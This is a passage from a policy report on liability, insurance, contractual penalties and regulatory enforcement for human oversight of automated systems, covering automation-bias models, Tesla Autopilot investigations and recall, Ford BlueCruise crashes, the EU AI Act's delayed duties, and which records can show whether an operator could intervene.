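The driver is responsible for the other 67% of the loss, or $26.80 a year. A driver who expected to pay that would spend $15 on a camera that prevented the loss, and the developer could fit the camera and charge for it. In practice, many drivers don't expect to crash, couldn't pay the damages, and dislike warnings.

*Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules* (Obidzinski and Oytana, 2025) models a company that chooses how accurate to make a program and an operator who chooses how much thought to give a decision after seeing the program's prediction. In this model, if the operator judges the program's accuracy correctly, the best rule makes her fully liable for harm to others. Full liability leads her to think hard enough and to pay more for an accurate program, which leads the company to invest enough in accuracy.

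This result does not hold when operators have automation bias. An operator who overestimates the program's accuracy sees less reason to think, and a smaller share of liability reduces that reason further. In the model, the two effects multiply. If the program is wrong in 10% of cases, but a doctor believes it is wrong in 5% and bears half the liability, she has a quarter of the incentive to think that she should have.

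Moving liability to the developer can still help, though it may do so by making the program less accurate. If operators overrate each improvement in accuracy, they overpay for it, and the developer invests too much in accuracy. Bearing some of the liability makes the developer cut back, and operators who see a less accurate program may think harder. If operators underrate improvements, the developer invests too little, and more liability could raise or lower its investment. Sharing the liability produces the ideal result only in a special case. For medical software, it seems better to correct doctors' beliefs directly than to reduce accuracy so that they pay attention. The traffic-light warnings in the trial by Qazi and colleagues tried to correct those beliefs.

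*Artificial intelligence, inattention and liability rules* (Obidzinski and Oytana, 2024) presents an earlier model, in which the operator has to intervene when the machine can't handle a situation, and becomes less attentive as the machine improves. Its worked example uses arbitrary units of money and assumes that the company sets a price every buyer will pay.

| System | Chance that the operator must intervene | Total cost to society | Profit if operators are liable | Profit if the developer is liable |
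|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Less autonomous | 60% | 41 | 11 | −1 |
| More autonomous | 20% | 39 | 7 | 1 |

The more autonomous system is best for society, but the company builds it only if it is liable. Under liability, the company could earn 2 instead of 1 by raising the price and selling only to the 75% of buyers who know that their attention lapses. The other 25% would go without a system that makes them safer. If development costs were slightly higher, the company might not build the system at all. This supports part of the Chamber of Commerce's argument in support of Tesla, but only where the system reduces total harm.

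In an extension of this model, every operator knows her limits and can choose to be more attentive. The best rule then puts no liability on the developer, because protecting operators from liability makes them careless. This is the clearest statement of the risk that one party's liability weakens the other's care, but it probably overstates that risk for drivers. As *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points out, people already have a reason to avoid accidents in which they could get hurt. Drivers who look at their phones despite the danger to themselves are unlikely to stop if their share of the damages rises from 67% to 100%. The risk is greater for a hospital, which can respond to lower liability by assigning fewer radiologists.

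A negligence rule can avoid this trade-off by requiring care from both the developer and the operator. Obidzinski and Oytana (2022) found in the first version of their automation-bias model that negligence generally gives the best result where courts can apply it. Their 2025 version excludes negligence because nobody can observe how hard a person thinks. But courts can observe some of an operator's effort. A driver-monitoring camera records where the driver looked, and hospital software can record how long a doctor kept a scan open. Such records let a court hold an inattentive operator responsible without excusing the developer.

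The developer's side may also include several companies, as when a firm builds a medical assistant on a general AI model that it rents from a larger company. In a version of the model in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), making the larger company liable leads it to raise its fees, and nobody's investment in safety changes. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns, however, that a party with no exposure to liability will invest too little, and that the designer of a faulty component often has none. Liability for a component therefore does most good when its maker can reduce what it owes by making the component safer.

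Deployers have a further reason to check AI output too little. According to *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), an organization that checks carefully also produces tools and knowledge that others can use, but it pays the full cost of checking. If it also bears almost none of the harm from bad output, its effort falls towards zero.

Developers can't predict their share precisely, because juries decide it case by case. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) examines how mock jurors who have blamed an AI system reassign that blame when they have to move it to people or companies. In one illustration, the AI has 15% of the blame and the company has 40%. The company's share rises to 55% only if jurors move all of the AI's share to it and none to the user or the victim. In the camera example, a difference of five percentage points is enough to change whether the developer fits the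 camera.

### Insurance for firms that cannot pay

Liability insurance lets a small firm pay for more harm than its own assets would cover. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced an exclusion for generative AI. According to the law firm Fenwick, the exclusion removes general liability cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal or advertising injury arising from generative AI. Fenwick compares this to cyber risk, which insurers first covered without mentioning it, then excluded, and later covered under separate policies.

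The exclusion is optional, and insurers seem keen to use it. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Insurance Journal, 2026) reports that by July 2026 a lawyer who handles coverage disputes was seeing more insurers ask state regulators for permission. PropertyCasualty360 (2025) lists an exclusion for punitive damages in the same set of new forms.

Whether the exclusion applies to safety-critical systems depends on how it defines generative AI. Big "I"'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, a notice for insurance agents, quotes the definition as covering a system trained on data "with the ability to create content or responses". A chatbot that advises doctors clearly qualifies. A camera that detects closed eyes creates no content in the ordinary sense, but an insurer could argue that its warning is a response.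 Until courts settle this, a developer may not know whether it is insured.

How losing insurance affects safety depends on the size of the company. A very large carmaker can pay its own damages, so losing cover gives it more reason to prevent accidents. Suppose instead that a small company's software has a 1% chance each year of causing $20 million of harm, and that an alert costing $50,000 a year would halve that chance. The alert would prevent $100,000 of expected harm a year. With no insurance and $2 million in assets, the company can't lose more than $2 million, so the alert would save it only $10,000 a year and the company would not add it. If the company had full cover and the insurer checked for the alert, the premium could fall by up to $100,000 a year, and the company would add it.

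If an insurer charges the same premium whether or not a company takes precautions, the company has less incentive to take them than it would without insurance. Any safety benefit from insurance therefore depends on insurers inspecting what they insure. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) cautions that insurers and their customers sometimes prefer lawyers to safety engineers as a way to limit liability. Companies may then conceal the findings of an investigation so that nobody can use them as evidence of negligence.

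A legislature could require developers to carry insurance, as drivers must. If insurers won't sell this coverage, the requirement would keep small developers off the market. A direct rule on the alert would be more precise, though it wouldn't compensate anyone hurt by a company that ignored it.

### Penalties written into contracts

Contracts can also create a financial incentive to maintain oversight. A hospital that pays a company to have people check AI output can't easily see whether those people are still capable of doing so. Bauer models a promise to pay compensation if the oversight fails. If the client can prove only half the failures, the promised payment must be at least twice the loss to compensate the client on average. English courts may enforce a payment of that size if it protects a legitimate interest and is not out of all proportion to that interest.

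In the model, the courts and the market depend on each other. Courts recognize an interest in real human oversight only if clients can tell which companies provide it, which requires penalties large enough to be convincing. The market can therefore settle into either of two states, one with large enforceable penalties and one with only ordinary compensation. A deep, long withdrawal of insurance could push it from the first state to the second, and it might stay there after insurance returned.

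This is a possibility, but the model is not evidence that it has happened. Bauer chose the model's parameters to fit legal sources and an earlier paper rather than estimating them from market data. He knows of no court that has recognized this interest. He founded and runs a compliance firm, so he has a commercial stake in the subject. Computer-checked proofs confirm part of the mathematics but can't show that judges behave this way. Even in the model, the damage is limited because the parties can redraft the contract so that the payment no longer counts as a penalty.

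### Using both, and whether compliance should be a defence

Shavell concludes that a minimum standard combined with liability is usually better than either alone. The standard ensures basic care from companies that can't pay damages or that victims rarely sue, and liability leads riskier companies to take more care. Because liability also encourages care, the standard can be lower than it would be under regulation alone. In his numerical example, possible harm ranges from $10,000 to $100,000, and regulation alone would require each company to spend $86.12 on care.

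| Company's assets | Chance of a suit | Better method if used alone | Best minimum alongside liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 90% | Liability | $70 |
| $70,000 | 65% | Liability | $76 |
| $60,000 | 50% | Regulation | $86.12 |

In the last row, liability is too weak to make anyone exceed the minimum, so the regulator has to set the same standard as if liability didn't exist.

This suggests using rules to require oversight features that nearly every product of a given type needs and that an authority can test once, such as an escalating alert or an automatic fallback. Liability is better suited to hazards specific to one product or workplace. Small medical-software companies probably need stricter minimum rules than large carmakers, since fewer victims will sue them and they have less to lose. This is an argument against letting them assess themselves just because they are small.

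Compliance with regulation should not be a complete defence to liability because, as Shavell argues, regulators can't consider every precaution. Developers often argue that if the regulator didn't require a feature, it must have decided that the feature wasn't worth having. But if a fire code doesn't mention oily rags in a cupboard, the regulator may simply have left such details to the courts.

This answer is weaker when the regulator examined the exact choice in dispute. UNECE's delegates chose five seconds for the first eyes-off warning, and if a jury later decided on four, the rule would become unpredictable and not necessarily better. Compliance should therefore count as strong evidence in the carmaker's favor on a point the regulator considered with full information. It shouldn't protect a carmaker whose camera fails when the driver wears sunglasses, or one that withheld test results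 from the regulator.

Statutory defences, such as those in Florida and Ohio, vary in how closely they follow this distinction. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* warns against blanket immunity in exchange for certification. With that immunity, a certified developer would save nothing in damages by fitting a $15 camera that the standard didn't require, however much harm it would prevent.

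## Where enforcement falls short

A law requiring a $15 camera changes a carmaker's decision only if the carmaker expects somebody to notice when the camera is missing or doesn't work. American investigators identified the weakness in Tesla's driver monitoring in 2017, but Tesla didn't recall the cars until more than six years later. The European Union passed a law requiring effective human oversight in 2024, then postponed the requirement before it applied to anyone because the technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

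### From recommendation to investigation

In May 2016 a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on drove into a lorry crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. NHTSA, which can order a recall, and the NTSB, which can only make recommendations, both investigated. NHTSA closed its investigation in January 2017 without identifying a defect trend. It noted that Tesla had added a "strike out" feature, which withdrew Autopilot for the rest of the drive if the driver ignored the warnings. The NTSB examined whether touching the steering wheel is good evidence that a driver is paying attention. Its *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*, an overview of its work on automated vehicles, calls that method inadequate, although most carmakers relied on it.

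The agencies could reach different conclusions because NHTSA had to decide whether the car had a defect that created an unreasonable risk, while the NTSB had to work out how to prevent future crashes. The NTSB could do that even if no one had broken a rule.

In 2017 the NTSB asked Tesla and five other carmakers to limit where their systems work and to monitor drivers better, recommendations that the *Benavides* claimants later cited. It also asked NHTSA to find a way to verify that carmakers enforced those limits. Volkswagen, Nissan and BMW explained their safeguards, and the NTSB accepted their answers, according to Claims Journal (2020). Most recipients reply within the prescribed 90 days, but Tesla had no formal correspondence with the officials who track recommendations. It did say that it had updated Autopilot to warn inattentive drivers more often. In October 2021 the NTSB's chair,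 Jennifer Homendy, repeated the request in a public letter to Elon Musk, which was about the strongest measure available to her. AP's *NTSB chair wants Tesla to limit where Autopilot can operate* (2021) reports that she complained Tesla had not responded in four years.

Even a satisfactory reply proves little. When IIHS tested a newer BMW system in 2024, it did not react to a covered camera lens.

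After another fatal Autopilot crash, in Mountain View, California, the NTSB turned to NHTSA, which could compel Tesla to act. In 2020 it asked NHTSA to evaluate whether Autopilot's limits and foreseeable misuse posed an unreasonable risk, to help develop performance standards for driver monitoring, and then to make those standards compulsory. NHTSA (2020) replied that June that it had not found that a defect investigation was warranted. It explained that a Level 2 system needs an attentive driver and is not meant to relieve the driver of any responsibility. It asked the NTSB to close the recommendation.

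NHTSA also declined to develop a way of verifying limits on use, calling the goal "complex, resource-intensive, potentially impractical". Those limits can involve road type, weather, light and traffic, and they differ between manufacturers and change with software updates. A geofenced system that works only on mapped roads may not switch on at a test track, where engineers would check its other safeguards. NHTSA doubted that one standard could cover all these systems and still be objective and practicable.

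These are good reasons not to write a single test for every limit on use, but much weaker reasons not to set a time limit for warning a driver who looks away. UN delegates set such a limit a few years later. NHTSA also pointed out that it could act against a defect without a standard. In August 2021, 14 months after the letter, it opened an investigation into Autopilot.

### What NHTSA found

NHTSA upgraded the investigation in June 2022 to study whether Autopilot made it harder for drivers to supervise the car. *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), the summary that closed the case, covers the agency's review of 956 crashes reported through August 2023. Investigators set aside about half because the data were insufficient, another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was not in use or the crash was otherwise unrelated, and they sorted the rest into three groups.

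| Type of crash | Number |
|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver had time to respond to | 211 |
| The car left the road after the driver switched off the steering feature by accident | 111 |
| The car left the road in slippery conditions | 145 |
| Total | 467 |

Thirteen of these crashes were fatal, killing 14 people. NHTSA concluded that Autopilot had a "weak driver engagement system" that didn't suit how much the car would do by itself. Autopilot was easier to switch on than other manufacturers' systems and did more of the driving, which made drivers overconfident. This led to foreseeable misuse and avoidable crashes.

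NHTSA was judging whether Autopilot's safeguards were adequate for the way people used it, and 211 crashes in which an attentive driver could have responded are substantial evidence that they weren't. It didn't need to show that people crash more often with Autopilot than without it, and the figures don't show that, because its summary does not compare the crashes with the miles driven. The second group is less familiar from the research on inattention. Those drivers may have thought the car was still steering when it had handed control back to them, which would be a failure to communicate who was steering.

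### A fix in nearly every car

NHTSA discussed its findings with Tesla in late 2023, and on 12 December the company filed a recall of 2,031,220 cars without being ordered to. Tesla accepted that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". The voluntary recall avoided a legal fight that could have lasted years, but it also left Tesla to design the remedy.

Besides the more prominent alerts and the suspensions for repeated inattention, the update made the steering feature simpler to switch on and off and added checks when drivers switch it on, according to Kahn and colleagues. It included no training.

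The recall delivered the software to nearly all the cars, but its completion rate doesn't show whether drivers started watching the road. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that Tesla had fixed about 90% of the cars by the first quarter of 2024 and 98.8% by the end of 2025. A recall that requires a workshop visit would have difficulty reaching that rate, because owners forget or don't bother.

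NHTSA began examining that second question on 25 April 2024, the day it closed the original investigation. According to NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024), it was concerned about 20 crashes involving updated cars and the results of its own preliminary tests. Tesla had also told the agency that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy, and that drivers could easily reverse it. The drivers who most need such a safeguard are probably the least likely to choose it. NHTSA also wanted to know why the recall did not include other updates Tesla had released that seemed to address the same problems.

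Twenty crashes among some two million cars don't prove that the update failed. To judge whether it worked, regulators would need to compare how often drivers looked away, and how often they crashed, before and after the update. Tesla is in the best position to supply those data. Nearly three years after the recall, NHTSA has not announced a conclusion, as far as the public record shows. In March 2026, when the NTSB reported on two later crashes, it still listed its 2020 request for an evaluation of Autopilot as open, though it considered NHTSA's response acceptable.

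Without an answer, other carmakers and regulators can't tell whether the update is worth copying or requiring. Drivers may also be relying on an inadequate safeguard while the high completion rate makes the problem look solved.

### California and the name "Autopilot"

The recall did not address how Tesla described the product. In 2022, California's Department of Motor Vehicles accused Tesla of misleading buyers with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving". The department licenses carmakers and dealers, so it can stop a company from selling cars in the state. The Washington Times (2024) reported that state and federal investigations into Tesla's claims were still under way in April 2024.

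In December 2025 the department adopted an administrative judge's finding that the marketing was misleading and threatened to suspend Tesla's dealer licence for 30 days unless the company corrected the marketing. In February 2026 it announced that Tesla had stopped using the term "Autopilot" in its California marketing, and it did not suspend the licence.

The case took more than three years, but Tesla complied within about two months of the final threat. A state that accounts for a large share of a company's sales can therefore influence it considerably without writing a technical standard. A more accurate name is a limited remedy, though. It may give new buyers better expectations, but it doesn't improve the driver monitoring in any car and is unlikely to change current owners' habits.

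### Later investigations and late rules

NHTSA has continued to investigate Tesla, and in October 2025 it opened an inquiry into 2.88 million cars with Full Self-Driving, a more capable system that still requires supervision. Xinhua's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026) reports that the agency was reviewing 58 incidents, including some in which cars ran red lights or drove on the wrong side of the road. The incidents included 14 crashes that injured 23 people. A year earlier, NHTSA had opened a separate inquiry into 2.4 million cars after four crashes in poor visibility.

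In April 2026, NHTSA closed another case, this one about a feature that lets owners move a parked car with a phone. Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026) reports that the agency knew of about 100 crashes but no injuries. Giving that feature a lower priority than cars that run red lights seems sensible, especially for an agency with limited staff. NHTSA had about 800 employees at the start of 2025, and federal job cuts that February removed roughly 4% of them, including some of its few specialists in automated vehicles.

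The agency's most recent case shows that self-certification lets a vehicle enter service before regulators check its compliance. On 3 September 2026, Tesla put a small number of Cybercabs, which have no permanent steering wheel or brake pedal, into commercial service in Austin, Texas, after certifying that they met every applicable federal standard. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the agency opened an audit the same day to examine the data behind that certification and whether Tesla had relied on a judgment that some standards didn't apply. A type-approval authority would have settled these questions before the cars carried passengers.

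Congress can order NHTSA to write a binding rule, but the order doesn't guarantee that NHTSA will write it. In November 2021, Congress gave the Department of Transportation three years to require all new cars to have technology that detects or prevents drunk driving. NHTSA asked for comments on possible requirements in January 2024 and received more than 18,000. The NTSB reports that NHTSA planned to finish analysing them in November 2026, two years after the deadline for the final rule, and had given no date even for a proposed rule. The NTSB concluded that the delay continues to expose the public to danger, but it has no power to penalise NHTSA for missing the deadline.

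NHTSA has been able to finish a rule when the test involves only the machine. In May 2024 it issued a rule requiring most new cars to have automatic emergency braking by September 2029. The car must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds up to 62 mph, including at night. Engineers can test this with a target on a track. Testing whether a car keeps an ordinary driver attentive after a month of use would be much harder, which may be one reason the United States has no standard for driver monitoring.

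### Crashes that regulators don't hear about

Since 2021 an NHTSA order has required manufacturers to report certain crashes in which a Level 2 system was on in the 30 seconds before impact, including any crash that kills someone, sends someone to hospital or sets off an airbag. The order helps only if the manufacturer learns about the crash, and two fatal crashes involving Ford's hands-free system, BlueCruise, show that the manufacturer may not.

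In February 2024 a Ford Mustang Mach-E hit a stationary car in San Antonio, Texas, killing one person. A week later another Mach-E hit a stationary car in Philadelphia, killing two. Ford learned of the first crash nearly two weeks later, from a post on an online forum. It learned of the second after a month, when federal investigators called. The cars sent Ford information about how drivers used BlueCruise, but not about whether an airbag had gone off.

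By the end of 2025, Tesla had reported 2,439 crashes, about 85% of all manufacturers' total. Ford had reported 35, and nine manufacturers had reported fewer than ten each. Tesla's numbers partly reflect how many people use its systems, and may also reflect how well they work. But Tesla learned of 83% of its reported crashes from data its cars sent automatically, while Ford's data programmes were not designed to detect these crashes. The NTSB concluded that the database probably misses many crashes.

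Manufacturers have an incentive not to collect good crash data, because it gives the regulator evidence against them and companies that collect little appear safer. The NTSB wants NHTSA to require new cars with Level 2 systems to notify their manufacturer automatically of any reportable crash. That would remove the advantage of collecting little data, and it would be cheap for cars that already have an internet connection. In June 2025, NHTSA gave manufacturers five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes.

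The reports can still prompt action against other carmakers. Shepardson reported for Reuters that NHTSA had three investigations of BlueCruise pending when the NTSB announced its findings.

### Europe's missing standards

The EU chose general duties, expecting technical standards to explain how to meet them. In May 2023 the European Commission asked the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards for high-risk AI by April 2025. They missed that deadline, and then missed the extended deadline of August 2025 that the Commission set in June.

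The first harmonised standard finally came out in October 2026. It covers quality management, which is how a developer organises its design work, testing and records. The standard on human oversight was among those still in preparation.

Lawmakers had meanwhile changed the timetable. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, explains that late standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities had made compliance more burdensome than expected. The Official Journal dates the Parliament's position to 16 June 2026 and the Council's decision to 29 June. The regulation is dated 8 July and was published on 24 July.

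| High-risk systems | Original start of duties | New start |
|---|---|---|
| Those in the eight listed areas, such as hiring and power supply | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Those covered by product-safety law, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The European Parliament and Council's amendment took effect on 27 July, six days before the first set of duties would have started. Companies that had prepared for August spent money earlier than necessary, while those that risked waiting for a postponement saved it. If companies expect the next deadline to move too, more of them will put off preparing.

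The Commission had proposed to start the duties once the standards were available, and no later than the new dates. Lawmakers chose fixed dates instead. If the standards bodies are late again, the duties will apply before the standards are ready unless lawmakers pass another amendment.

### Systems already on sale

The postponement will affect some systems for much longer than 16 months. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that systems in the listed areas that are already on the market on 2 December 2027 must meet the new requirements only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not they are modified.

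Suppose that in November 2027 a developer sells a private gas company software that controls the pressure in its pipes. The software could run for 15 years without having to meet the Act's human oversight requirement. A competitor that sells a similar product a month later would have to meet it from the start.

The case for exempting older systems is that developers can't easily redesign the interface of a product they finished years ago, and that an operator used to one layout may make mistakes with another. But the exemption rewards companies for selling quickly before the deadline and changing little afterwards. A developer that has thought of a better alarm might hold it back for fear that the update would count as a substantial modification. Lawmakers could let developers improve oversight features without losing the exemption, or give every safety-critical system a final compliance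 date, as the Act already does for public authorities.

### Authorities and fines

Member states were supposed to name the authorities that enforce the Act by 2 August 2025. The amendment's reference to delays at national level shows that this process ran late. Once named, an authority also needs staff who can tell, for example, whether an interface lets a radiologist notice a mistake.

Outside bodies that already assess medical devices and similar products may, under certain conditions, also check those products against the AI Act for 18 months from 27 July 2026. That period ends in January 2028, about six months before the duties for those products begin. The bodies can apply for full authorization at any time, but if many apply late, developers may have to wait for the few that are authorized.

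Under the amendment, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, will also have sole responsibility for many systems whose developer built the underlying model, with exceptions where a specialist authority already supervises the sector. This puts expertise in one place and avoids 27 different national interpretations. Lawmakers say the Commission should give the office enough permanent staff, but only in the explanatory part of the law, which does not bind anyone to a number.

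The fines look severe on paper. A company that breaches the main duties on high-risk systems can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million. The fine for giving an authority incorrect or misleading information can reach €7.5 million or 1% of turnover.

For small companies the maximum fine is the lower of the two figures, and the amendment extends similar relief to companies with fewer than 750 employees that stay under certain financial limits. Such a company with a turnover of €150 million would face a fine of at most €4.5 million. If it had a 2% chance each year of being caught without proper operator trials, its expected fine would be €90,000 a year, even if the authority always imposed the maximum. If the trials cost €200,000 a year, the company would save money by skipping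 them. It would be easier for the authority to change that by inspecting more often than by persuading lawmakers to raise the maximum.

Authorities can also order a company to correct a system or take it off the market, which may frighten a small developer more than a fine. But they can't use these powers to enforce the oversight duties until those duties apply.

### Two readings of the delay

Supporters of the postponement say companies can't follow rules that nobody has explained. Without a standard, a hospital supplier could spend a million euros on trials and then find that the authority wanted a different kind. Small companies would suffer most because they can't afford lawyers to guess what "effective" oversight means. Assessors would also be guessing and might reach opposite conclusions about similar products.

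Some critics think the amendment does too little for companies. The legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". On this view, the amendment delays companies' excessive duties until 2027 without reducing them.

The opposite criticism is that the delay leaves people without protection. A job applicant ranked by a hiring program in 2027 has no assurance under the Act that the person supervising the program can overrule it. Other laws still offer some protection, including those on discrimination, data protection and product safety. But lawmakers passed the AI Act because they thought those laws were not enough, and the committee's delay has not reduced the risks.

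The first argument is convincing for duties that depend on measurement, because a developer needs to know how to test operators and what results would be good enough. It is much less convincing for duties that anyone can understand without a standard. A developer can already list its product's known failures in the instructions, and an employer can give the person supervising the system enough training and the authority to reject its output. Lawmakers could have started those duties in August 2026 and postponed only the ones that needed a standard. The postponement they chose is simpler, but it delays some of the protections that are easiest to provide.

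### What a log can prove

Even a well-staffed authority with a finished standard would have to establish what happened in a particular case, usually starting with the system's logs. Suppose a hospital's log shows that a program reported a brain scan as normal and that somebody using a doctor's account clicked "accept" three seconds later. The log doesn't show whether the doctor had opened the scan, could have rejected the result without asking a manager, or still had time to change the patient's treatment.

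*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (Janssen, 2026) explains why adding more entries of the same kind to a log won't show whether a person could have intervened. An ordinary log records that an action happened, when it happened and whether the system permitted it. An investigator also needs to know who had the authority to intervene at that moment and how long they had. If the log doesn't contain that information, analysis can't recover it. Protecting the log against tampering doesn't help either, because it shows only that nobody altered the log.

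Janssen argues that a useful record must label events in legally relevant terms, so that an investigator can tell a real opportunity to intervene from a notice on a screen. It must also connect events, for example by linking a decision to the authority the person held when making it. A record that does both can still be dishonest, and the oversight it describes can still be poor. Janssen has proposed an experiment in which three panels of experts would try to answer the same questions, each using a more detailed record than the last. If the panel with the plain log did as well as the one with the fullest record, the theory would be wrong or trivial. Janssen reports no results yet, but the argument about what a plain log leaves out is persuasive without them.

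The Philadelphia crash shows that a detailed log can also be misleading. For the last five seconds before the crash, the Ford's monitoring system recorded that the driver was looking at the road and classified her as attentive with high confidence. But a photograph it took two seconds before impact shows her holding what looks like a phone between the steering wheel and the windscreen. The NTSB concluded that she had probably been using it. She was also drunk, and the car was travelling at 72 mph in a 45 mph zone.

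Without the photograph, Ford's data would have suggested that the monitoring worked and an attentive driver inexplicably failed to brake. The car's speed also affected how long the driver had to intervene. The NTSB calculated that at the speed limit she would have had a clear view of the stopped car for nearly eight seconds, enough for an attentive driver to avoid it.

The module that recorded the operation of Ford's BlueCruise system saved only the two seconds before the Philadelphia crash, and it failed to record the San Antonio crash at all. Another data programme missed the last five and a half minutes of the San Antonio trip. Ford technicians had to decrypt the Philadelphia data. Investigators might have had even less to work with, because no federal rule required Ford to record how BlueCruise was operating. The NTSB had been asking for such a requirement since 2017.

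### Records that would show more

Developers and deployers could record much better evidence of whether a person was able to intervene. For the hospital, it might look like this.

| What an ordinary log shows | What it leaves open | A record that would help |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor clicked "accept" | Whether the doctor examined the scan | Which images the doctor opened, and for how long |
| The doctor's account could reject results | Whether the hospital let doctors use that power | The approval rules in force at that moment |
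| The result appeared at 14:02:11 | Whether there was time to act on doubts | When treatment started, and the last point at which a different decision would have changed it |
| The doctor rejected no results that month | Whether there were any mistakes to catch | How many deliberately planted mistakes the doctor caught |

The hospital should also record how many scans the doctor had to check that hour. Spending three seconds on one scan may be a lapse by the doctor, but if the hospital scheduled 1,000 scans for an eight-hour shift, the doctor had an average of 29 seconds for each, and the hospital shares the blame.

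For a car, the equivalent would be a longer recording of the road, the driver's gaze and hands, every alert, and the moment the system first detected the hazard. A recording of the thirty seconds before a crash would show far more than a recording of the last two. Investigators should be able to read it without the manufacturer's help, since the manufacturer has an interest in what it shows.

The last row of the table matters most because it measures performance. Suppose a doctor accepts 1,000 results in a row. The log would be the same whether the software made no mistakes and the doctor was right to accept every result, or the software was wrong in 2% of cases and the doctor missed about 20 mistakes. If the hospital had planted 50 mistakes and the doctor had caught 45, an inspector would have good evidence that the oversight worked, at least for mistakes of that kind. The hospital would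 have to withdraw each planted result before it could affect a patient.

Filming drivers and timing doctors are forms of surveillance, and an employer could use the data to punish people who work slowly. People also adapt to what is measured. A doctor who knows that the hospital counts viewing time can leave a scan open while answering email, much as Tesla drivers learned to nudge the wheel. The law could reduce these problems by requiring cars to overwrite recordings unless there is a crash, and by limiting hospitals' use of the data to safety and investigations. Planted mistakes are harder to game, because the doctor has to look at the scans to find out which results are false.
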